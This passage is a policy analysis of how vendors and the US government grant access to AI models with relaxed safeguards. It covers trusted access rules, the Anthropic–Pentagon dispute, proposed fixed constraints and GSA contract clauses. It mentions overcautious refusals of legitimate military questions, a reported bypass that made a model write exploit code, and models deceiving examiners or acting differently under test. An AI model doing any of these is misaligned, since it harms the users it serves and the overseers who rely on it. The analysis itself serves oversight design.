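None of these published rules appears to set an expiry date for approvals. The vendors rely instead on their power to withdraw them. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend access without a refund. They also require customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to tell the company when anything in their application changes.

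Users can lose access without misusing the system. Individual Daybreak users need a physical security key, and OpenAI can remove their approval if they no longer have a qualifying one registered. To regain access, they must verify their identity again and go through another review, even if they register a new key. OpenAI also removed access from some individual users after finding a fault in its verification process, and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

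OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules offer applicants little protection against being wrongly refused. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which helps if they have better evidence but not if the reviewer misjudged what they had already submitted. Neither company's rules describe an appeal to someone outside the company.

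A fixed expiry date would let the customer plan for renewal and make the vendor check whether the need still exists. Anthropic missed an opportunity to make that check when it reorganised its programme. Members of Project Glasswing, its earlier invitation-only scheme for Mythos, moved into Specialized Access without needing reapproval for current models, although new applicants to that tier face an in-depth review.

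### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic's rules for governments are much less specific. When Anthropic considers changing its usage policy for a government body, it weighs five things:

- whether its models suit the proposed use;
- the agency's legal authorities;
- how willing the agency is to keep talking with Anthropic;
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes;
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency and its use of AI are under, including laws, regulations and public commitments.

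The fifth consideration, whether a court or legislature can examine the customer's work, has no equivalent in the trusted access rules. Those rules require a security firm to prove its competence, but not to show that it is subject to this kind of oversight. Oversight matters more for an intelligence agency, which can keep its use of a system secret and may have a say in the rules that govern it. An approver should ask which bodies can inspect the agency's use of AI, and ask for proof that they have the access and staff to do so.

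An agency should also prove its legal authority by citing the statute or order that covers the specific task, because a general power to collect intelligence may not extend to a particular group of people or type of data.

Anthropic does not say how it weighs the five considerations or whether failing one rules an agency out, so an outsider cannot use them to check a decision. Testing firms know that a recent credit for finding a vulnerability may qualify them for Red Team Access, but agencies have no comparable standard.

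The earlier October edition of the cyber programme says Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. The exceptions page, by contrast, lets selected agencies seek looser terms. These positions are compatible because the cyber programme relaxes technical safeguards without changing the usage policy, while the exceptions change the policy itself. But an agency could apply for both, and the approver should then consider the combined effect.

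As of March 2026, the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigned Level 2 to models that might show early signs of dangerous capabilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make weapons such as biological ones, and it required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft.

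The Level 2 limit fitted the Claude 3 models Anthropic supplied when it introduced the exceptions. Since Anthropic moved its most capable models to Level 3, the page has excluded the models an agency would probably most want. Unless the Department of War's models stayed at Level 2, Anthropic probably either negotiated separate terms with the department or didn't update the page. Separate terms seem more likely, because the department's policy permitted offensive cyber operations, which the page does not mention as a possible exception. An approver should record the safety level of the exact model supplied and decide again when the vendor replaces it.

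### The US government as approver in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use two companies' newest models. President Trump signed an order on 2 June setting up a voluntary review of advanced systems before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

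The dispute was about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. DIGIT reported that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that other models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, said almost nobody in his industry believed the government's action had a factual basis.

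On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had previously had access to Mythos. Fable 5 stayed blocked, although it was the version with more safeguards. The government apparently relied on who the customers were, much as a trusted access programme does, but published no criteria for choosing them.

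OpenAI announced a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the preview at the government's request and had told the government which partners were participating. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 approved customers. It also quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, describing the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight."

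Both restrictions were short. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the two models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access resumed the next day, though at first only some American organisations regained Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had evaluated Sol, and that OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

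The government may have had good reasons that it could not publish, but it could still have given each company a written explanation under secrecy rules, with a review date and conditions the company could enforce. The nationality condition was unenforceable, which turned a restriction on foreigners into a shutdown for everyone.

### Who should approve

The vendor knows the model best, since it has the test results, the records of past misuse and an idea of what each safeguard prevents. But it usually does not know whether an agency's legal claims are correct, and it has a financial interest in approving requests. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee Daybreak access. This is a good rule, but outsiders cannot see whether large customers are approved more easily.

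A government can confirm an agency's legal powers and may have classified information about threats. It depends partly on the vendor for technical facts, as the evaluation of Sol suggests. It also has interests other than safety. When the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models, the Department of War was in a legal dispute with the company over limits on military use. The Decoder calls that dispute a likely factor in the block but offers no direct evidence, and the suspicion is hard to rule out because the Commerce letter lacks detail.

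The conflict is greater when the government is also the customer, because the agency that wants fewer limits is then part of the government that decides whether fewer limits are safe. This could happen under Anthropic's current rules, because the company reviews with the US government every application for Specialized Access, and government teams can apply. At a minimum, the officials who review an application should not answer to the agency that made it.

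An independent panel could include a technical tester, a lawyer with security clearance and a specialist in the customer's field. It would know only what the vendor and the customer showed it, and its members might want future work from either of them. The panel may also be too cautious, because its members would not bear the consequences of refusing a customer. None of the programmes described here appears to use such a panel, so there is no record of how well one would work.

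Each approver best suits a different part of the decision. Vendors can handle routine requests from security teams, because a panel would add delay for little benefit. For a government customer, the vendor should assess the technical change, a separate part of government should confirm the legal authority in writing, and a panel should have the power to refuse. The same applies to any customer that wants changes to training or less monitoring, since outsiders would find it hard to detect either one later.

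### An invented request

Suppose a customs intelligence agency asks a vendor for a version of its model with "no refusals" and no stored logs. The agency wants 40 analysts and several partner police forces to use it for two years. The analysts summarise seized shipping documents. A deputy director signs the request and cites the law that lets the agency examine foreign cargo.

The agency supplies 200 typical tasks, and the base system refuses 31 of them. It refuses 24 because of classification markings and five because a filter reacts to descriptions of explosives hidden in cargo. The last two tasks ask how to assemble a device. When the vendor adds system instructions saying that the users are cleared analysts, the model completes 22 of the 24 tasks with classification markings. Raising the filter's threshold allows the five explosives tasks.

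The justice ministry confirms the agency's legal powers. A panel of three, whose fee does not depend on the outcome, then issues this decision:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accept classified documents | Approved, through system instructions | Instructions fix most refusals. Retraining could affect other subjects |
| Summarise reports of hidden explosives | Approved, through one filter threshold | The work is within the agency's legal powers |
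| No refusals on any subject | Refused | The analysts do not need instructions for making a device |
| No stored logs | Refused. The agency keeps the logs, and its inspector general can read them | Secrecy is a reason to keep logs from the vendor, but not to have none |
| Access for partner police forces | Refused | They have different legal powers and have not applied |
| Two years | Six months | The agency's legal authority comes up for renewal then |

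The approval names the 40 analysts and takes effect only after the vendor has tested the altered system. It ends early if the vendor replaces the model or the agency's legal powers change. The vendor may suspend access immediately if it learns of use outside the approved work. It must then give written reasons within five working days, and the agency can ask the panel to review them. If the agency does not apply for renewal, the vendor restores the base settings on the expiry date.

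## Deciding which safety constraints stay fixed

A vendor that judges each request on its own merits may eventually remove every safety limit, because each customer asks for a different change and each change can look reasonable. To prevent this, the vendor can decide in advance on fixed constraints, which are safety settings that no customer can have removed, whatever its need or legal authority.

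A long list of fixed constraints would stop customers from doing lawful work, but a short one may omit a constraint whose removal causes irreparable harm. Vendors and the US government disagree about what belongs on the list and whether a vendor may impose one on a government at all.

### The existing answers

Anthropic has "hard constraints", which are behaviours Claude should never engage in. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company mostly prefers to teach the model judgement and reserves these rules for "especially high-stakes behaviors". Such rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but the company warns that they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. One hard constraint forbids meaningful help with bioweapons attacks, according to Fortune (2026).

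It is unclear whether the hard constraints apply to an altered system. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) "is written for our mainline, general-access Claude models", and the company says in it that it has "some models built for specialized uses that don't fully fit this constitution". Anthropic promises to keep evaluating how such models can meet the document's core objectives, but this passage does not name the models or the parts that do not fit. A version for an intelligence agency might keep every hard constraint or lack several. An examiner should ask Anthropic which ones apply to the exact model it supplied.

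OpenAI's equivalent is the top level of its Model Spec, which the February 2025 edition defines as "Rules that cannot be overridden by developers or users". Most of these rules forbid a model to do anything that might lead to a catastrophe, physically injure someone, break the law or weaken the chain of command (OpenAI's ranking of instructions). The October 2025 edition calls these rules root-level rules. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, links to an edition of 18 December 2025 and says that lower levels still cannot override the root and system levels.

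An agency that builds its own application counts as a developer, so its instructions cannot override these rules. But OpenAI writes the rules and could train a model on different ones, so they are not fixed for OpenAI.

OpenAI's three red lines for defence work rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens' behaviour. The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the matching contract clause applies only where other rules require human control. OpenAI says its cloud-only hosting closes this gap, because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. That is plausible for a drone that must keep working when it loses its connection, but less so for a weapon that stays connected to a data centre.

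The Department of War holds that the law should be the only limit. Hegseth wrote on 27 February 2026 that the department must have unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have blocked nothing the department planned to do, and the dispute was mainly about who has the right to set them.

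### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

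Amodei gave separate reasons for each refusal. He said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December 2025 to early March 2026. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out that the threat to use the Act treated Anthropic as essential to national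 security, while the threatened designation treated it as a danger to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He made formal determinations under two procurement laws on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

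Anthropic went to court over both designations on 9 March.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: injunction against the government | 8 April: no pause in the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |
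| Latest known position | Permanent injunction | Designation stands, rehearing requested |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin's March injunction suspended the measures but did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing vendors. In August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also held that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreements over contract terms. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

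The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, deferred more to the Pentagon. In its April order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed the risk of financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

The court upheld the designation in September, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. It treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless, and attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's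 refusal of a contract term rather than its public statements. The law covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" the technology. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as reading those words to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

This interpretation could affect any vendor with fixed constraints. The department could treat a limit as a security risk even if the vendor discloses it and cannot interfere with the system. The ruling lets the department exclude the vendor's products from its own contracts, but it does not force the vendor to remove the limit.

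Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, claiming in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

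The request appears to be still pending in December 2026, although the latest reports date from November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The prediction is weakly supported because it relies on only three major cases since 2018 in which the circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

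The department has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC interview of 20 November in which Michael said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. This is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court record. He may have meant other Anthropic terms, but the report does not identify them.

### Should the law be the only limit on a government?

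The main argument for allowing any lawful use is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said a company could not expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The argument gets stronger as the number of capable vendors falls. If every leading laboratory refused the same use, their executives would in effect be making military policy. OpenAI says several other laboratories generally share its red lines.

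A company that declines to supply a product for one purpose leaves the government free to pursue that purpose by other means. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. The law blog Notice & Comment noted that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, but instead invoked a rarely used law.

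The word "veto" fits better when a vendor wants to approve individual operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, the arrangement Michael described would make a company employee part of an urgent military decision. A vendor should settle its limits before delivery and stay out of decisions about particular operations.

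Amodei's point about outdated law is the main counterargument. An agency may lawfully hold or buy location records, public posts and camera footage. When people connect these by hand, the labour involved limits how many citizens the agency can profile, but a model could profile millions. Legislators who relied on that limit, perhaps without realising it, may never have written a rule against such profiling. OpenAI and the department added a clause on purchased personal data to their contract within days of signing, which suggests that a general reference to the law had left some doubt.

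A company is still a poor substitute for a legislature. It can change its terms without public debate, and a new owner may not share the old one's principles. The terms may also be vague, so an agency and a vendor could disagree in good faith about how many people a search must cover to count as "mass surveillance". The vendor can partly address this by defining the prohibited use precisely and reviewing the definition whenever the law changes.

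The military's most practical objection is that a limit may fail soldiers in the field. If a unit under attack asked a system to identify approaching drones, the system might misclassify the request as forbidden and refuse. The operator would have no time to rephrase it or call the vendor. Michael originally warned of deliberate interference, but the government later shifted its argument to the risk that Anthropic might deliver a corrupted update. The D.C. Circuit's point about training is harder to dismiss, because a trained refusal can block an operation without any sabotage. Every model FitzGerald and colleagues tested refused some of the veterans' military questions.

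However, Anthropic's two limits were only contract terms, so they could not make the software refuse anything. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so the limits evidently did not make it useless in wartime. Soldiers can also prepare for a refusal they know about in advance, for example by keeping another system ready. And if Amodei was right about Claude's reliability, removing the limit on autonomous weapons could endanger soldiers too. The objection is a good reason to test thoroughly for false refusals, but it does not justify removing every limit.

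The case for outside limits is strongest when a customer controls its own overseers. A government can classify the records of what its system did, dismiss an inspector and replace officials who object. A legal limit gives little protection if nobody can discover that the government has broken it. Large surveillance programmes and violent crackdowns have usually needed many people, some of whom might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. An AI system that does their work removes many of those chances to resist. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against abuses within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

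Vendors are not ideal overseers either. They earn money from the customer, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude. A company that decides what a government's systems may do also gains power. It makes more sense for vendors to preserve the records and controls that judges, legislators and inspectors need than to oversee the customer themselves.

Letting a customer agency put an AI system to any lawful use is a reasonable default when the law addresses that use and someone outside the agency can enforce it. Even then, it is a poor rule if the harm would be irreversible or the agency can hide what it does.

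### Four tests for a fixed constraint

The arguments suggest four tests. These tests are a proposal, and no vendor, court or government appears to have adopted them as a set.

- Severity and irreversibility: could removing the setting lead to many deaths, or to other serious harm that nobody can undo? Anthropic reserves its hard constraints for high-stakes behaviour for a similar reason. If people can correct a mistake, the vendor can experiment and learn from it.
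- Harm to outsiders: would the harm fall on people who did not agree to the contract? A customer can accept risks to its own work, but not on behalf of a city near a weapons laboratory.
- Checking the customer: could someone independent discover misuse in time to prevent the harm? An inspector who receives a report a year later may help to punish the offender, but cannot recall a weapon design.
- Oversight itself: would removing the setting prevent people from discovering misuse or stopping the system? If so, they could no longer rely on any of the other limits.

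A vendor should keep a setting fixed if removing it would disable oversight, or if removing it would cause severe, irreversible harm to outsiders and nobody independent could prevent that harm in time. Other settings can be changed for a customer with a proven need.

This rule gives weight to the government's arguments. Constraints on a dangerous use can still be changed, but only if a court or an independent inspector can effectively supervise that use. The rule also gives customers a reason to accept inspection, because better checks can make more settings negotiable.

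### The tests applied to eight settings

| Safety setting | Severe, irreversible harm if removed? | Harm to outsiders? | Independent check in time? | Oversight disabled? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing documents because they are classified | No | Rarely | Often | No | Can change |
| Refusing to write attack code for authorised security tests | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually, through logs and the tested system's owner | No | Can change for vetted customers |
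| Refusing to help build mass-casualty weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No | Fixed |
| Banning attacks on people without human approval | Yes | Yes | No | No | Fixed |
| Banning mass surveillance of the customer's own population | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Often | Fixed |
| Keeping logs of use | Not directly | Not directly | Not without logs | Yes | Fixed, but the storage place can change |
| Refusing to deceive examiners | Not directly | Not directly | No | Yes | Fixed |
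| Keeping a way to stop the system | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | No | Yes | Fixed, but who holds it can change |

Fixed constraints should depend on what the user wants to do rather than on how secret the material is, because a document's classification marking does not show whether helping with it is dangerous. An altered system could handle most classified documents without harming anyone, but a classified design for a biological weapon would still fall under the constraint on mass-casualty weapons.

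Attack code is a harder case, because stolen or misused code can damage systems whose owners never agreed to a test. The constraint on it can still be changed because the owner of the tested system can confirm the authorisation and the vendor can examine the logs. If neither check exists, the vendor should refuse the change. A request to attack a power grid without its owner's consent would fail for the same reason, whatever the customer's credentials.

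The weapons constraint is difficult to write for defence laboratories, which study dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and detectors. A ban on the whole subject would stop that work. The constraint should instead cover practical help with making, improving or releasing a weapon. OpenAI's biology programme has a similar boundary. The constraint should apply even if the laboratory is secret and has good security, because a dishonest employee could copy a working set of instructions in seconds.

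The entry on autonomous weapons is the most open to dispute. The table covers only attacks on people, because a system that intercepts incoming missiles may have to act faster than a person can approve each shot. Such a system still needs testing, since it could mistake an airliner for a missile. Supporters of autonomous weapons could argue that a future model might make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. Amodei's objection concerned Claude's present abilities, so good evidence that a later model is reliable could answer it. But reliability would not remove every objection, because a government might use a very reliable weapon against its own citizens.

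The constraint on domestic surveillance stays fixed only when an agency collects or analyses information on large numbers of people without individual grounds for suspicion. A search that a judge has authorised for a named suspect passes the test on checking, so a vendor could allow it. Deleting a mass programme's files would not undo a wrongful imprisonment or an election that the agency distorted by intimidating candidates. Such a programme can also disable oversight directly if it monitors judges, journalists or legislators.

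The logging result conflicts with Microsoft's practice of letting approved Azure customers opt out of storage. Under these tests, Microsoft could allow this only if the customer kept its own logs and someone outside the unit using the system could read them. The customer can choose where to store the logs, how to encrypt them and who has clearance to see them.

The rule against deceiving examiners needs to be narrow. An agency may have good reason to keep information from an examiner without clearance, and its system can openly decline to answer. The vendor must not supply a model that gives examiners false answers, hides a setting from a cleared examiner or behaves more cautiously when it detects a test. The rule does not prevent an agency from using AI to mislead a foreign army.

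Armed forces reasonably refuse to accept a switch that lets the vendor stop the system. The department could hold that control instead, provided that an authority outside the unit using the system can order a shutdown. On isolated machines, someone with physical access has to carry out the order.

### Keeping a fixed constraint in place

A vendor should write down where it enforces each constraint. It can enforce a rule on weapons through both the model's training and an external filter, so that a fault in one does not leave the system unprotected. The limit on surveillance is harder to build into a model, because the model may receive only a few records at a time, with no sign that they belong to a programme covering millions of people. Enforcing this limit depends on the usage policy and on someone who can see the whole pattern of use.

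If a rule turns out to block harmless work, or new evidence changes the answer to one of the tests, the vendor should revise the published rule for all customers and give a date and a reason. If it instead grants one agency a private exception, the constraint is no longer fixed, and other customers and the public will be relying on a promise the vendor no longer keeps. Any published list should also state whether it covers specialised models, which would close the gap left by Anthropic's constitution.

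A vendor that keeps a constraint may lose a customer. Anthropic told the district court that if the government's measures stood in full, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other department-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Few smaller vendors could absorb a comparable loss. A vendor should therefore decide before negotiating which constraints it would give up a contract to keep. A rival may still accept terms that the vendor refuses, and only a rule that binds every vendor, such as a law, would prevent that.

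## Writing oversight into the purchase contract

Once a vendor has decided which limits to keep, it must write them into the contract. The contract also settles who may change a setting after delivery, who must be told about it and who may test the system. An external examiner has no rights under the contract unless the vendor and the customer include them. Neither has much reason to, since the vendor wants to protect its trade secrets and the customer wants to protect its operations.

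A government contract for AI usually combines an order, some standard government clauses and the vendor's own terms, including its usage policy. If these documents conflict, an order-of-precedence clause determines which one prevails. An examiner should read that clause first, because a usage policy that prohibits surveillance has no effect if a higher-ranking document permits it.

### The March draft of the GSA clause

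The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buyer, can set terms for many AI contracts at once through a standard clause. It released a draft of one such clause, 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a commentary by the law firm Burr & Forman, describes the draft's rule on refusals as "clearly written in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic". The draft does not mention the dispute, but the timing makes the connection plausible.

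GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies, though refusals required by law would still have been allowed.

The vendor did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply, so the ban applied to the usage policy, the system instructions and the filters, but not to trained refusals. Two vendors with the same policy could have had very different duties, because a vendor would have had to lift a limit enforced by a filter but could have kept one trained into the model. A vendor that wanted to keep a limit would therefore have had a reason to move it into training, where it is hardest to adjust and most likely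 to affect other subjects.

The draft also required a vendor to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially reduced safety guardrails. The vendor had to describe the change, the reason for it, how the vendor had evaluated it and any new limitations it brought. This notice is close to a change record, but the vendor could send it after the change and did not need approval. The vendor did not have to report a stricter filter under this rule, even though one could stop an agency's work without warning.

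The testing terms were stronger. The government could run automated tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and the vendor had to supply the tools to do so. The results would therefore apply to the altered system rather than the public one. The government could also keep its benchmarks, data and methods secret. This secrecy stops a vendor from training its model to pass the benchmarks, but it also prevents the vendor from challenging a bad test and anyone else outside the government from judging whether the tests were any good.

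The draft treated custom models as the government's confidential information. Its definition of custom development covered fine-tuning and special configurations made for the government under the contract, and most of the altered systems fit that definition. A vendor could not use such a model for anyone else's benefit without written permission from the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract. An external examiner who asked the vendor for access would probably have needed that permission too. The government could not disclose the vendor's confidential documentation unless a specific law required it.

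Vendor staff would also have seen less of how an agency used the system. The draft called for "eyes off" handling, which limited human review of government data to what was strictly necessary to run the service or respond to incidents. The vendor would have had to log each time a person accessed the data and make the log visible to the government. This protects secrets and discourages snooping, but makes it harder for a vendor to notice that a customer has broken the usage policy.

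In an individual order, the parties could revise several parts of the clause, including the refusal rule, the "eyes off" rule and the notice of weakened guardrails, but not the government's rights to test and suspend the system. An examiner who reads only the standard clause may therefore miss the terms that apply to that order.

### The June revision

On 17 June, GSA published a revised version that covered only large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind Claude and ChatGPT. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the revision dropped the ban on refusals and the licence for any lawful purpose. The new licence covered only commercially available features, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

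The clause still overrode the vendor's terms when they conflicted, but it no longer had a rule on refusals. A vendor's usage policy could therefore apply again unless another part of the contract overrode it. For example, a vendor could decline a surveillance task under its policy, but it could not rely on its standard terms to train models on the agency's data.

The June version kept the requirement to give notice within seven days of weakening guardrails and added protections for vendors. According to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026), the government could still withhold its benchmarks unless it took adverse action. This compromise is sensible because a vendor that faces a penalty needs to see the test it failed. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026)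 lists a chance to correct a breach before termination and a trade-secret exemption from the duty to supply documentation. The exemption could weaken oversight considerably, because a vendor may regard its system instructions and filter settings as trade secrets.

Many agencies buy a model from a company that did not develop it and may not know what the developer has changed. The June version therefore extended its duties through the whole supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that these duties reached developers and operators who might not be party to the main contract.

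### The final clause

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. It used a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before it completes formal rulemaking. Koses (2026) states in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. Contracting officers may add the new terms to existing contracts but do not have to, so an altered system bought earlier in 2026 may not be covered by them.

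The clause applies only if LLM functionality is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A model that agency analysts use to summarise documents would normally meet both conditions, but a vendor's internal office tools would not.

In the table, "not reported" means that the law firms and news outlets cited here do not describe the term in that version.

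| Term | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals under the vendor's policies | Banned | Ban dropped | No return of the ban reported |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Commercially available features | A licence to use the LLM. Exact scope not reported |
| Conflict with the vendor's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails, subject to law and mandatory clauses |
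| Notice of weakened guardrails | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days, for material changes |
| Notice of other material changes | 30 days ahead, for changes to the listed AI systems or their providers | 30 days ahead | 30 days ahead, for example before replacing a model |
| Access to a new model before the old one goes | 30 days, or 15 for minor versions | 30 or 15 days | Best efforts, if an outside developer retires the old model |
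| Government testing | At any time, with secret benchmarks | Benchmarks secret unless the government takes adverse action | Right to test kept. Secrecy of benchmarks not reported |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Custom models | For the government only, and confidential | Not reported | For the government only. Confidentiality not reported |
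| Preserving logs after a security incident | At least 90 days | Not reported | 90 days |

All three versions require notice of weakened guardrails. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final version also requires notice of a material change that degrades performance. That could include a new filter that blocks too much, so the government may now hear about some tightened settings as well as loosened ones.

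The government's right to suspend the system became stronger. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who welcomed the change because AI tools "can often behave in unexpected ways". But an agency no longer needs a performance problem to suspend a system, so it could also use the power as leverage in an unrelated dispute. The right to test could be misused in a similar way, because the government may assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. An agency that can fail a model on an undefined test can pressure the vendor to change the model's answers.

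The final clause also gives an agency some means of reconstructing what a system did. Its human oversight terms require "commercially reasonable means" of intervention and traceability, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If a system searches for documents or takes several steps before it answers, the agency must be able to get a summary of the recorded steps through an audit trail. The summary does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning, so it could show that a system searched a database of phone records, but perhaps not why.

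The government's right to logs is less certain. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the final definition of "Data Outputs" omits metadata and system logs, both of which the government would have owned under the March draft. The final clause separately protects information that reveals how the government uses AI, which may cover some logs. An agency that wants its inspectors to have the logs should name them in the order rather than rely on the definitions.

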